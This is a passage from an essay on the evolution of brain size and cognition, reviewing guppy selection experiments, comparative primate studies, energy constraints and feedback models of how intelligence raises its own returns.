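While the fly experiments selected for performance, Alexander Kotrschal and his colleagues selected directly on brain size, using guppies descended from wild stock in Trinidad. They began with three groups of 75 pairs. Weighing a guppy's brain requires killing the fish, so the experimenters let each pair produce at least two broods, then killed the parents and compared their brain weight with the weight expected for their body length. In each group, the offspring of the 30 pairs with the relatively largest brains continued one line, and the offspring of the 30 pairs with the relatively smallest continued another, as *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes.

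Brain size responded quickly to selection. *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish* reports a 9% difference in brain size between the large-brained and small-brained lines after two generations. The difference was 13.6% in the fourth generation, according to *On the role of body size, brain size, and eye size*, and 15.4% by the fifth, according to *Brain size does not predict learning strategies*, which also reports an 11.9% difference in the number of neurons.

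Large-brained females did better than small-brained females in a test of number learning. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe disputed that this showed better learning, and Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) defended their original interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*. In a later experiment, described in *A larger brain confers a benefit*, Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues (2014) found that large-brained males learned the way through a maze to a female faster than small-brained males did.

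It is still uncertain what the larger brains improved. *Artificial selection on relative brain size reveals a positive genetic correlation* (Kotrschal, Lievens et al., 2014) found that the large-brained fish also had more "proactive" personalities. A bolder fish might explore a test tank sooner, get more practice, and score better without being a better learner. The advantage also did not extend to every test. When 96 females from the seventh generation had to learn which cue led to food and then relearn it each time the cues swapped, brain size did not predict their learning strategies. The maze and number results make some cognitive benefit likely, but they don't show that a 15% larger brain makes a guppy better at learning in general.

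The larger brains had costs too. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* cites the guppy lines as evidence of a trade-off between the brain and other tissues that use a lot of energy, in this case the gut. *The quick are the dead* adds that the large-brained fish tended to have fewer offspring.

Despite these costs, large-brained females survived better when they lived with predators, but large-brained males did not. One possible reason is that breeding for brain size also changed the males' sexual traits. Male guppies attract females with bright colours, which might make the males easier for predators to find.

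The predator test is especially valuable because the experimenters did not decide in advance that the cleverer fish should survive better. Of these experiments, it comes closest to measuring a fitness return. But offspring were counted in a separate experiment from the survival test, so we can't infer whether a large-brained female in a stream full of predators would leave more young over her lifetime. The breeding design also lacked an unselected line between the large-brained and small-brained ones, so the difference in survival might be a gain from a larger brain or a loss from one that selection had made too small.

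### From flies and fish to larger brains

The cost of cognition, like its benefit, seems to depend on the niche. *What are the costs of learning?* describes parasitoid wasps bred to learn quickly, which lived as long as their controls, had as much fat and laid as many eggs. The only sign of a cost was that their learning ability gradually declined once selection for it stopped. But these wasps lived in comfortable conditions, whereas the most serious cost in flies appeared when larvae were short of food.

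The disadvantage seen in larvae may not apply to birds or mammals. Fly larvae have to find their own food, and those from lines selected for learning did worst when food was scarce. Parents who feed their young could make up for much of such a disadvantage, as van Schaik and colleagues argue they do for the energy demands of larger brains. Fifty generations is also very little time for evolution to find a way to learn with less of a disadvantage. Mery and Kawecki's selected lines already differed in how much training reduced their egg-laying, so results from the first few dozen generations may overstate the long-term disadvantage to a species.

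The benefits of learning are as hard to generalize to other niches as the costs. *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions* found that flies in a greenhouse learned which fruit smell went with good food about as well as they did in the laboratory. But a greenhouse has none of the competitors and few of the dangers of a wild niche, and the benefit of learning to choose between apple and orange is weak evidence for the value of planning a hunt or learning a craft from others.

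A breeding experiment measures costs and benefits near an animal's current level of cognition, which may not show how they would change over a much larger increase. The tripling of the human brain since the australopiths is equivalent to nearly eight successive increases of 15.4%. In the investment model, the benefit curves 2 ln(1 + *x*) and 2√*x* both rise at a rate of 1 at *x* = 1, so an experimenter who made a small change there could not tell them apart. At *x* = 9, the first rises at 0.20 and the second at 0.33. If each unit of cognition had a cost of 0.25, selection at that point would favour more cognition on the second curve and less on the first.

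## Comparisons across species: which ways of life go with large brains

An increase of 15% is large for a breeding experiment, but living primates differ almost a thousandfold in brain size, according to Powell, Isler and Barton (2017) in *Re-evaluating the link between brain size and behavioural ecology in primates*. If the returns to cognition depend on the niche, some of this variation should correlate with how species live. Biologists test this by comparing many species. These comparisons cover millions of years of evolution, which no experiment can, but nobody controls which species ends up in which niche.

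Brain size is also an indirect guide to the benefits of cognition. In the investment model, the best investment depends on the ratio *B*/*c*. A way of life can therefore support a large brain because cognition brings large benefits (a high *B*) or because a brain is easier to sustain (a low *c*), and much of the dispute in this field is about which explains a given pattern.

### How a comparative study works

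A researcher collects average figures for each species, such as brain volume, body mass, group size and diet, and fits an equation like

log(brain size) = *a* + *b* × log(body mass) + *d* × (feature of the niche) + remainder.

Body mass is in the equation because larger bodies need larger brains to run them. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) estimated *b* at about 0.59 across 128 primate species when body mass was the only predictor. We would then expect a primate twice as heavy as another to have a brain about 50% larger. The number *d* shows whether species with a particular feature have larger or smaller brains than we would expect from their body mass.

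Related species are not independent evidence. Suppose a small-brained ancestor took to eating leaves and gave rise to ten leaf-eating species, while a larger-brained fruit eater gave rise to ten fruit-eating ones. A plain regression would treat all 20 species as separate evidence that diet and brain size are linked, although the two traits might have come together by chance just once. Researchers therefore use a family tree of the species and allow close relatives to differ from the regression's predictions in similar ways, so that ten close relatives count for much less than ten distant ones.

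Body mass alone explains most of the variation in brain size, 80% in Grabowski and colleagues' sample and 94% among the 40 primates in *Whatever you want* by Wartel, Lindenfors and Lind (2019). The explanations based on niches are competing accounts of the remaining variation.

### Company, food and habitat

The best-known explanation for large brains is social. In 1992 the psychologist Robin Dunbar compared 38 genera of primates and found that those with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, tended to live in larger groups. In *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, Shultz and Dunbar (2022) argue that larger groups are harder to live in because more animals compete for the same patches of food and their needs and daily schedules diverge, not because of the number of companions itself. To stay together, they have to coordinate their travel,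 limit aggression and form alliances. Studies of monkeys, apes, humans and other mammals have found that individuals who are well integrated into their groups live longer and have more young, so social skill plausibly has a high fitness return.

Another explanation is diet. Fruit is scattered and ripens at different times, so an animal that eats it may need to remember where and when to look. In *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) compared 144 species, a much larger sample than in earlier studies. After they allowed for body size and ancestry, diet predicted brain size but several measures of social life did not. Powell and colleagues also found larger brains in primates with larger home ranges, the areas they regularly travel.

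But fruit also provides more energy than leaves. Shultz and Dunbar had earlier attributed the link between diet and brain size in primates to the energy a large brain needs. Dunbar (2026) combines the two explanations in *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*. He finds that brain size increased in primates that relied on large groups rather than large bodies for protection against predators, but that it could increase substantially only in species that ate more fruit. On this account, group life raised *B* and fruit lowered *c*.

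Dornhaus cites a 2016 study by Navarrete and colleagues for the claim that animals with varied foods and habitats rely more on learning, especially extractive foragers, which have to get their food out of something such as a shell. In 2002, Reader and Laland compared about 30 primate species and linked the size of two brain regions, the neocortex and striatum, to social learning, innovation and tool use.

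These foraging skills are difficult to separate from social ones. Shultz and Dunbar recorded which of 11 behaviours occurred in 68 genera of primates. Innovation, tool use, extractive foraging, social learning, deception, alliances and the policing of conflicts tended to occur together, and a single underlying dimension that included all seven accounted for 52% of the variation. They take this as a sign that primates use a general ability for both foraging and social problems. If so, a regression that tests group size against diet may be dividing up a benefit that comes from both.

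Variable habitats have a less predictable effect. According to the cognitive buffer hypothesis, which Sol developed, a larger brain helps an animal cope when conditions change, for example by finding new food in a bad season. Mountain chickadees fit this idea, since their memory is better where winters are harsher. But a brain is also hardest to feed in a bad season, and one study of frogs found smaller brains in more seasonal habitats. Animals can also store fat, and *Evolution of neurometabolic frugality in harvester ants* mentions the proposal that fat and large brains are alternative ways to avoid starvation. A more variable habitat can therefore raise both *B* and *c*, and we can't tell from the variability alone which will rise more.

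### Species that can afford a large brain

The largest differences in relative brain size between vertebrates seem to depend more on the energy needed to grow and run a brain than on how useful the brain is. A bird or mammal has a brain about ten times as large as that of an average cold-blooded vertebrate of the same body size. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, point out that even the birds and mammals with the simplest diets and social systems have much larger relative brains than fish with more complex ones.

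Their explanation extends Karin Isler and Carel van Schaik's "expensive brain" hypothesis, which holds that a species can evolve a larger brain only if it can meet the brain's high and constant demand for energy. They tested two predictions. The first was that species with larger newborns have larger adult brains, because parents who invest more in each offspring give its brain a head start. The second was that species with warmer bodies have larger brains. When an animal cools down, its brain's energy use falls much less than the rest of its body's, so the brain uses a larger share of the animal's energy while working less well.

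The analysis of newborns covered 2,580 species. Species with larger newborns had larger brains among birds, mammals and cartilaginous fishes (sharks, rays and their relatives), but not among fishes, amphibians and reptiles that abandon their eggs. In a smaller sample of 1,059 species, larger newborns and higher body temperature were each associated with larger brains, and their combined effect was greater than the sum of their separate effects. Most cartilaginous fishes are cold-blooded, but many nourish their embryos, and their relative brain size is similar to that of birds whose chicks feed themselves from hatching.

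This is good evidence that energy limits brain size, although some of the data are rough. For fish, Song and colleagues had to use water temperature in place of body temperature, and they had too little data to include feeding after birth for most groups. The niche could still matter in other ways, because warm blood and devoted parents make a large brain possible but do not explain why one species with both has a larger brain than another.

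### A test of behaviour in 36 species

Researchers who use brain size to compare cognition across species assume that larger brains bring better cognition. MacLean, Hare and colleagues (2014) avoided this assumption in *The Evolution of Self-Control* by directly testing 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds.

In one task, an animal found food in container A three times in a row. The experimenter then put food in A again but moved it to container B while the animal watched. To succeed, the animal had to search B instead of returning to A. In the other task, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then replaced the cylinder with a transparent one, and the animal had to keep going round to the end instead of reaching straight for the food and hitting the wall.

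Species with larger brains did better, mainly because of absolute rather than relative size. Brain volume explained at most 60% of the variation between species in the cylinder task and in the average of the two tasks. Brain size relative to body size explained only 3% of the variation in the average. The Asian elephant was an exception to the overall pattern, with the largest brain but the lowest score in the container task. The weak result for relative brain size is a problem for the many studies that use it as a proxy for intelligence.

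Among the primates, the number of types of food a species eats predicted performance, while group size and the percentage of fruit in the diet did not. Together with brain volume, the number of food types explained 80% of the differences in performance between primate species, and it had the larger independent effect. If a broad diet merely supplied energy for a large brain, it should not predict performance once brain volume is in the equation. MacLean and colleagues' result therefore suggests that a varied diet raises the benefit of cognition as well as helping to supply the energy for it. However, the 80% comes from only about 14 species, which is few for an equation with two predictors. *Inhibitory control tests in non‐human animals*, a 2025 review, also cites contrary evidence that pheasants that performed poorly on such tests had broader diets.

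Critics also doubt that the tasks measure self-control. *The comparative science of "self-control"* welcomes the dataset but argues that it reveals little about how self-control evolved. Later tests also weakened the link with absolute brain size. MacLean and colleagues had tested few birds, and *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that these birds did as well as apes on the cylinder task, despite having much smaller brains.

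A 2025 reanalysis, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals or birds*, found that monkeys and apes were the only animals to score reliably above chance in the container task. The comparison included only three bird species and one rodent species, too few to rule out the ability in either group. MacLean and colleagues had also found that, among non-primates, species with larger brains did better on the cylinder task.

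### When a lineage leaves the niche

If a way of life keeps brains large by rewarding cognition, brains should shrink, or at least grow less, in lineages that give it up. Primates that switched from fruit to leaves provide a test. Grabowski and colleagues estimated that, over the 73-million-year history of the primates, leaf eaters would end up with relative brain sizes 36% to almost 50% lower, depending on mating system, than similar species that did not specialise in leaves. Many leaf-eating monkeys adopted this diet recently, and the model predicts that their brains are still shrinking.

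These estimates have wide margins of error, and in one of the two comparisons the standard error is larger than the effect. The model also compares only living species, so it can't show whether a leaf eater's brain shrank or just grew less than its relatives' brains. Fossils, including those of small-brained humans, are better evidence on that point.

Even if leaf eaters did evolve smaller brains, there would be two possible explanations. Leaf eaters need a large digestive system, which may leave less energy for the brain. They may also no longer need the skills that helped their ancestors find fruit. Grabowski and colleagues consider both explanations compatible with their results.

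The largest downward shift they found was near the origin of the marmosets and tamarins, small South American monkeys, and was unrelated to leaf-eating. It coincided with a change to a mating system in which one female mates with several males. Marmosets and tamarins also raise their young cooperatively. Shultz and Dunbar describe cooperative breeders as having fixed roles, such as breeder and helper, which leave little room for individual strategies. Social life may therefore have become less demanding for these monkeys. But very few species have this mating system, and a single shift could have many causes.

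Hibernating mammals have smaller brains than other mammals. Song and colleagues attribute this to the time the animals spend at low body temperature, when a brain works less well. A simpler diet or fewer companions would not easily explain the difference.

The contrast between open-water sticklebacks and their relatives near lake bottoms, which learn landmarks, fits the same principle for a single skill. The clearest evidence is still the experiment in which fruit flies became worse at learning under enforced monogamy. The experimenters changed the niche and observed the result, whereas in primates we have to reconstruct both the change in niche and the change in brain.

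### Do the results survive a change of data?

Grabowski and colleagues list 17 earlier studies of primate brains that favoured different explanations, including diet, home range, group size and mating system. Powell and colleagues examined how far such disagreements come from the data by running the same analysis on two datasets on primate behaviour, with identical brain measurements. Brain size was linked to home range and to being active by day in one dataset, but only to home range in the other. When they restricted both datasets to the same set of species, brain size was linked to diet in one and to home range in the other. Group size had little effect in any of these analyses.

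When Powell and colleagues analysed only the species in a 1981 dataset of brain measurements, group size did appear, together with leaf-eating, in the best models for both collections. Wartel and colleagues report that most earlier studies of primate brains relied on that dataset. Some of the support for the social explanation may therefore reflect which species had been measured.

Wartel and colleagues tested every possible combination of six predictors on 40 species, so each predictor appeared in 32 combinations. The table shows how often each of five predictors was statistically significant.

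| Predictor | Significant for whole brain size | Significant for neocortex size |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit in the diet | 26 of 32 | 0 of 32 |
| Lifespan | 26 of 32 | 6 of 32 |
| Number of females in the group | 4 of 32 | 32 of 32 |
| Age at which females mature | 2 of 32 | 11 of 32 |
| Innovation | 0 of 32 | 0 of 32 |

A researcher who tried only a few combinations could have reported support for several explanations. Published findings also changed with the data. DeCasien and colleagues had reported a link between fruit-eating and brain size, but it was no longer significant when Wartel and colleagues added more data on the species' ways of life. With different brain measurements, group size became significant instead.

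They also recalculated "Dunbar's number", the natural size of a human group, which Dunbar had predicted from the neocortex to be 150. With more data and a correction for shared ancestry, the estimate fell to 22, with a 95% prediction interval from almost zero to about 310 million. The relationship between neocortex and group size across primates is evidently almost useless for predicting the group size of a single new species.

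Shultz and Dunbar reply that the results are more consistent than they look. They combined 44 published analyses and found that social behaviour generally goes with absolute brain size and the neocortex, while diet and the pace of life go with relative brain size. Wartel and colleagues' own table shows much the same pattern, with fruit significant for the whole brain and female group size for the neocortex. Studies that measure different things may therefore get different results without any of them being wrong. *Linking the evolution of two prefrontal brain regions to social and foraging challenges in primates* makes a related case for studying particular brain regions, because they can evolve separately.

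This reply has some merit, but Powell and colleagues point out that supporters of the social explanation have also used whole brain size, on the grounds that the neocortex makes up so much of the brain that the two are closely related. Shultz and Dunbar combined significance levels instead of effect sizes because too few studies reported the necessary figures, so their method is better at showing that an effect exists than how large it is. They acknowledge that selective publication could inflate the result.

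Grabowski and colleagues argue that the usual regression obscures real links between brain size and niche because it treats a species as if it had adapted to its current niche instantly. If brains take millions of years to adjust, a species that has recently changed its diet will have a brain that still partly fits its old one. Their model estimates the speed of adjustment and accounts for the niches that a species' ancestors probably occupied. With it, they found support for both diet and social life as influences on brain size. Mating system was the main social factor, while group size had a slightly negative effect.

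Earlier models may have been too simple, but the newer model has many categories relative to the number of species. Among the monkeys of Central and South America, diet and mating system explained 93% of the variation in brain size that remained after accounting for body size. That sample had 32 species in six combinations of diet and mating system, so some of the close fit could be due to chance.

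### How much the niche explains

Body size alone explained 77% of the variation in brain size in one of Powell and colleagues' datasets and 73% in the other. Adding all five of their ecological and social features raised these shares to 80% and 75%. In Grabowski and colleagues' model, diet, mating system and group size explained 31% of the variation that body size did not. Even this higher estimate leaves about two thirds of that variation unexplained. Errors in the data probably hide part of the effect, because the figures for group size and diet come from field studies that used different methods on different populations.

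The pattern also differs between kinds of animal. *Why big brains?* found links with both diet and social life in primates but only with ecology in carnivores. A 2026 study of octopuses and their relatives reached the conclusion in its title, *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*. But *Social fish have larger brains and greater relative telencephalon sizes* reports a social effect among wild fish of the same species. A feature such as group size may indicate a demanding social life in some kinds of animal but not in others.

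The returns to cognition very probably vary between niches. The breeding experiments show this for learning in flies, and the broad agreement that ecology matters to primate brains makes it likely for larger brains as well. But no single feature of a species' way of life reliably predicts how large those returns are. In primates, a varied diet is perhaps the best guide, because it predicts both cognitive performance and brain size. Across vertebrates, the ability to supply the energy a brain needs predicts brain size better than any known use of the brain does.

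As Dunbar and Shultz (2017) stress in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, almost all of this evidence is correlational. The cause could run in either direction. A varied diet might select for flexible animals, but MacLean and colleagues suggest that the most flexible individuals may also be the most likely to discover new foods. Cleverer animals would then broaden their diet, and the broader diet would make cleverness more useful to their descendants. The correlation across living species would be the same whether or not this had happened.

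## Models in which intelligence raises its own returns

If clever animals are the most likely to discover new foods, and those foods then make cleverness more useful, the best level of intelligence for a species depends on how intelligent it already is. The investment model left this out by treating the benefit *B* as fixed, which gave a single best investment, *x* = *B*/*c* − 1. But an animal's niche includes its rivals, mates and partners, and in some species what earlier generations learned. All of these can change as a population becomes cleverer, and *B* can change with them.

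### Adding feedback to the investment model

The extension below is an illustration with invented numbers, like the model it builds on. Let *X* be the population's average investment in cognition, and let

*B* = *B*₀ + *kX*.

Here *B*₀ is the benefit the niche would offer if nobody invested anything, and *k* is the amount that each unit of average investment adds to it. One animal hardly affects the average, so selection favours whatever *x* is best given everyone else's *X*, which is (*B*₀ + *kX*)/*c* − 1. The population stops changing when this best *x* equals *X*. That happens at

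*X* = (*B*₀ − *c*)/(*c* − *k*).

With *c* = 1 and *B*₀ = 2, the equilibrium investment is 1 without feedback, 2 when *k* is 0.5 and 10 when *k* is 0.9. Suppose the population evolves all the way to the current best investment before *B* adjusts. With *k* = 0.5, investment rises from 1 to 1.5, then to 1.75, then to 1.875, and each step is half the size of the one before. With *k* = 1, it rises from 1 to 2 to 3 to 4 and never reaches an equilibrium. When *k* is above 1, each step is larger than the last. As long as *c* is 1, *k* works like the neutron multiplication factor in Yudkowsky's reactor.

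Endless growth depends on each extra unit of cognition having the same cost as the last. If the marginal cost rises, growth stops. For example, if the cost is *x* + 0.05*x*² instead of *x* and *k* = 1, marginal benefit equals marginal cost when (2 + *X*)/(1 + *X*) = 1 + 0.1*X*, which gives an equilibrium of about 2.7.

| Strength of feedback, *k* | Equilibrium with cost *x* | Equilibrium with cost *x* + 0.05*x*² |
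|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 1 | none | 2.7 |
| 2 | none | 10 |

A population at 10 could have reached that level through fairly strong feedback if the burden per unit stayed constant, or through much stronger feedback if that burden rose. We therefore can't infer from the size of a species' brain how strong the feedback that produced it was.

Feedback can also leave a population stuck with no investment in cognition. With the same rising cost, but with *B*₀ = 0.8 and *k* = 1.5, investment that starts below about 0.59 shrinks to zero, while investment that starts above it grows to about 3.4. The same niche can then hold, for millions of years, either a species that invests nothing in cognition or one that invests a great deal.

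The model describes how the reward for extra intelligence changes, not whether anyone ends up better off. If cleverer rivals reduced everybody's reproduction by the same amount, the best level of investment in intelligence would not change. The same equation can therefore apply to an arms race that benefits nobody or to a store of knowledge that benefits everyone.

### Rivals

The biologist Richard Alexander, and later Mark Flinn and colleagues, argued that human ancestors dominated their surroundings so thoroughly that competition with one another became the main source of selection on their minds. Deception, manipulation and alliances led to social success, which led to more offspring.

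Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, simulated this process in populations of 50 to 150 individuals. Males invented strategies for winning contests over mates and copied strategies from others. Genes controlled how easily a male learned a strategy and how many he could hold. Both traits started at zero, and an increase in either lowered the chance of surviving to adulthood. Depending on the settings, a male who won every contest could father young with up to 5, 10 or 20 females.

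In the model, learning ability and memory capacity barely changed for thousands of generations. Each is useless without the other, so a mutation that improved only one of them did harm. Growth began when both kinds of mutation happened to last long enough in the same population for their carriers to learn something. With realistic settings, this took 5,000 to 25,000 generations. After that, every strategy in circulation increased the benefit of being able to learn another, and both traits reached high levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations. Growth started sooner in larger populations, which produce more mutations, and in populations with fiercer competition for mates.

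Gavrilets and Vose attribute the end of this growth to the drawbacks of a large brain, but these drawbacks were mild. By their formula, an individual with the highest possible value of both traits would still have a 78% chance of reaching adulthood. In one set of runs with a maximum capacity of 64 strategies, average capacity reached 57 when the most successful male could have 20 mates, and 47.5 when he could have 5. Capacity grew most of the way to a limit that the modellers had chosen, so the simulation is better evidence that a runaway process can start than of where it would stop. The strategies also became simpler over time, because simple ones spread faster. The males ended up with many simple strategies, which is quite different from the reasoning that makes human intelligence unusual.

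An arms race in intelligence can arise without fights over mates. In *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012) simulated individuals whose small neural networks decided whether to cooperate when each could gain by exploiting the other. In the simulations, intelligent strategies selected for still more intelligence.

*Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* objects that competition of this kind doesn't explain why primates form close-knit groups at all, since an animal that others keep exploiting would do better to leave. This seems to be more a gap in the explanation than a refutation, because something else, such as predators, could keep the animals together, and the arms race could follow.

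### Mates

Mate choice can create feedback even when intelligence has no other use. Once most individuals prefer clever partners, an individual who picks a dull one will tend to have dull children, who will struggle to find partners. The preference and the trait can then reinforce each other until the trait seriously endangers survival. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed that human intelligence evolved this way, and Dornhaus favours his explanation.

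She argues for sexual selection partly because the human brain grew quickly and became far larger than those of related species, as sexually selected ornaments often do. She also argues that early humans did not become more numerous as their brains expanded, and may have gone through population crashes around the same time. She thinks sexual selection also explains why no other savannah mammal or group-living primate became as intelligent. Which trait sexual selection exaggerates is largely arbitrary, so the human brain might be as much of an accident as the peacock's tail.

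The argument from population size is weak, because a useful trait can spread through a stable or shrinking population. Dornhaus also holds that a scientific explanation of human intelligence has to predict how intelligent unstudied species will be. An explanation that relies on an arbitrary choice of trait does this poorly. The best experimental support for some role of mating is still the fruit fly experiment in which males became worse at learning under enforced monogamy, though the males probably used learning to compete for females, not to impress them.

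### Food that cannot adapt in time

In 1987 John Tooby and Irven DeVore proposed that humans occupy a "cognitive niche", a way of life that depends on reasoning, tools, cooperation and shared knowledge. Pinker (2010) develops the idea in *The Cognitive Niche*. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved speed, armour or poison to protect itself. Predators normally evolve ways round these defences over many generations, and their prey evolve new defences just as slowly. Humans can invent a trap or a method for removing a poison within one lifetime, so the organisms they eat cannot evolve new defences fast enough.

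Pinker gives the example of Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon, who smoke armadillos out of their burrows. They watch for smoke to find the other entrances, seal them, and listen at the ground for movement to decide where to dig. On one hunt, after the hunters had dug several holes without finding the animal, a man tied a knot in a long vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it. The others heard the knot knocking underground, dug at that spot and found the armadillo.

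Prey that cannot adapt in time make intelligence valuable, but they don't make it more valuable as intelligence increases, so in the feedback model they raise *B*₀ without changing *k*. Pinker's feedback comes from know-how, cooperation and language, each of which increases the reward for the others. A hunter who can talk can trade what he knows for food or favours, language is worth more when companions have something useful to say, and cooperation with non-relatives requires remembering who returned a favour. Pinker thinks that other species experience the same pressures in weaker forms, and that human ancestors had a head start because they walked upright and had hands that could grip.

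This is a plausible account of how *k* could be positive, but Pinker offers no equations, so we can't use it to determine whether the feedback was strong enough to run away. He also concedes that humans are too unusual for the statistical comparisons that would normally test such an idea.

### Knowledge that builds up

Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, modelled feedback through shared knowledge. They treated the brain as a store for useful knowledge of any kind, from how to find water to how to manage rivals. A larger brain can hold more knowledge, but it also raises the risk of dying before reproducing unless the individual acquires enough knowledge to offset that risk. In their simulation, an individual with an empty brain of size 50 has a 25% risk of dying before it reproduces, and one with an empty brain of size 100 is certain to.

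A young individual can learn alone, gaining knowledge in proportion to its brain size, or copy its parent, gaining a fraction of what the parent knew. It may then learn a second time, either alone or from knowledgeable members of the group. Genes control brain size, the tendency to copy, the tendency to learn from non-parents and the ability to pick the best-informed teacher. Groups with more knowledge can support more members. Each run started with 50 groups of ten individuals and lasted 200,000 generations, about five to six million years for humans.

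These assumptions allow a feedback loop in which knowledge supports larger groups, and larger groups offer more to copy. Selection then favours good copiers with brains large enough to hold what they copy, so more knowledge survives into the next generation. Most simulated species never entered this loop, and their members continued to learn mainly on their own. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted a species as having cumulative culture if an individual with an average brain would have less than a 0.1% chance of discovering the group's average knowledge alone.

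Accurate copying mattered most. If each learner kept 85% of what the teacher knew and added nothing, only a fifth of the original knowledge would be left after ten generations. Learners in the simulation could do better by choosing good teachers and sometimes improving on them by luck. Even so, cumulative culture could evolve only once copying was about 85% accurate if the ancestors already copied one another, and close to 100% accurate if they learned alone, which is more realistic.

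The ancestors also had to learn well enough on their own to produce knowledge worth copying, but not so well that copying brought no advantage. In their environment, knowledge had to be useful enough to outweigh the disadvantages of the brain needed to hold it. The most knowledgeable individuals also had to have only slightly more offspring than the rest. If they had far more, large brains evolved quickly for solitary learning, the population lost the variation from which good copiers might have evolved, and it often died out.

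The rarity of cumulative culture in these runs is not an estimate of its rarity in nature, because the number of simulated species of each type depends on the settings the modellers chose. They also deliberately put copying at a disadvantage, since an individual that tried to copy in the second period but didn't look beyond its parent learned nothing more. Copying accuracy was fixed within each run. Muthukrishna and colleagues suspect that it would have risen if it could evolve, which would make the feedback stronger than in their model.

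Feedback through culture can overlap with the other kinds. In *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains*, Markov and Markov (2020) argue that almost any skill could drive the process if it is mentally demanding, has to be copied accurately and helps its owner reproduce. They use Gavrilets and Vose's simulation as an example. The arms race in that simulation is also a form of feedback through culture, because the males copy their strategies from others.

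### Longer lives

Intelligence may raise its own returns by keeping intelligent animals alive. Pinker reports that among hunter-gatherers studied by the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, men do not produce as much food as they eat until age 18. Their output peaks at 32, stays high until 45 and then slowly declines until 65. The economist Arthur Robson, quoted by Econlib, argued in 2001 that hunter-gatherers with the death rates of chimpanzees could never recover their investment in children.

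Small differences in the annual risk of death greatly affect how many children survive to adulthood. If 5% of young people died each year, about 40% would reach the age of 18. If 2% died each year, about 70% would. Any knowledge that made life safer would therefore make a long childhood more valuable, and a longer childhood would leave time to acquire more knowledge.

In the earlier example, each year of adult life added 0.5 to *B*. If each unit of average intelligence lengthened adult life by one year, *k* would be 0.5, and if it added two years, *k* would be 1. This feedback must eventually weaken, because intelligence can prevent starvation and accidents much more easily than it can prevent ageing.

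### What would produce a brain of human size?

The models described so far show that feedback could enlarge a brain, but not that it would produce one of about 1.3 kg in a body of about 50 kg. González-Forero and Gardner (2018) tried to explain these masses in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*. In their model, a female divides her energy at each age between her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. Her brain acquires skills, which she uses to obtain energy by foraging alone, foraging with a partner, outwitting another individual, or joining a partner to outwit another pair.

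González-Forero and Gardner took the brain's energy needs from published measurements. They then varied the proportions of the four challenges and looked for the mixture that led to adults of human size. The best match was 60% foraging alone, 30% foraging with a partner, 10% competition between groups and almost no competition between individuals.

These percentages are the shares of each type of challenge that individuals faced, not how much each type contributed to human brain size. Solitary foraging enlarged the brain. Foraging with a partner made it smaller, because each individual could rely on the other's skills instead of growing a larger brain of her own. Competition between groups usually reduced brain size too, probably for the same reason, although it shrank the body even more. In this reconstruction, ecological challenges therefore caused all of the growth in the human brain,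 and social challenges limited it.

Arms races occurred in the model when there was moderate competition between groups and plenty of cooperation, but brain size then cycled or collapsed instead of staying large. Getting energy from large-brained rivals was so hard that individuals did better to stop investing in their brains and reproduce early. The males in Gavrilets and Vose's model avoided this problem because they competed for matings, and losing a contest did not make it harder to feed a brain. Whether an arms race can last may depend on whether rivals compete for the energy their brains need.

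Ecological challenges can't be the whole explanation, since every animal has to find food. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, human-sized brains evolved only when returns to skill diminished slowly, so that a young forager who already knew a lot still gained much from learning more. They suggest that culture might have made this possible, because a learner surrounded by skilled people does not run out of things to learn, but they did not model culture. If they are right, the feedback in human evolution worked mainly by making returns to skill diminish more slowly.

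The close match with human brain and body mass is less impressive than it sounds, because the modellers could adjust the proportions of four challenges and the shape of the benefit curve to reproduce those two numbers. The model also predicted the timing of human childhood, adolescence and adulthood fairly well, which is stronger evidence in its favour, although it was less accurate about brain size early in life.

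*Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) used the same energy budget but followed evolution step by step instead of calculating only its endpoint. Its model reproduced the brain and body sizes of seven species of humans and their extinct relatives, and changed the account of what selection acted on. Fertility in the model depends on the number of mature egg follicles in the ovaries, and selection directly favoured more follicles, not larger brains. Brains grew because the genetic variants that produced more follicles late in development also produced larger brains, presumably because a skilled adult had more energy for reproduction.

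A large brain can be useful even without "direct" selection for it. "Direct" selection here means only the effect of a trait on reproduction when all other traits stay the same, so a brain that aids reproduction by obtaining energy has no direct effect. The link between brains and follicles appeared only where foraging was difficult and returns to skill diminished slowly, so the 2024 model still requires intelligence to be useful.

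Its results also depended on where evolution started. With the mixture of challenges that suits modern humans, brain size could collapse unless the ancestors already grew large bodies. Two lineages that entered the same niche might therefore end up with very different brain sizes, as in the feedback model with a threshold.

### What stops growth

Energy limits brain growth in nearly all of these models. Richer food or a smaller gut can put off the limit, but not indefinitely.

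Birth may be another limit. Pinker mentions the difficulty of giving birth to a baby with a large head, as do Muthukrishna and colleagues, and the traditional view is that a pelvis suited to walking upright cannot be much wider. But some anthropologists, including Holly Dunsworth, have argued that pregnancy ends when it does because the mother cannot supply the fetus with enough energy for much longer, whatever the width of her pelvis. In González-Forero and Gardner's model, brains stop at human size because of the energy they use, which gives some support to the idea that birth was not decisive. Much of the human brain's growth takes place after birth, so a limit on the size of a newborn's head pushes more of that growth into childhood but doesn't fix the size of an adult's brain.

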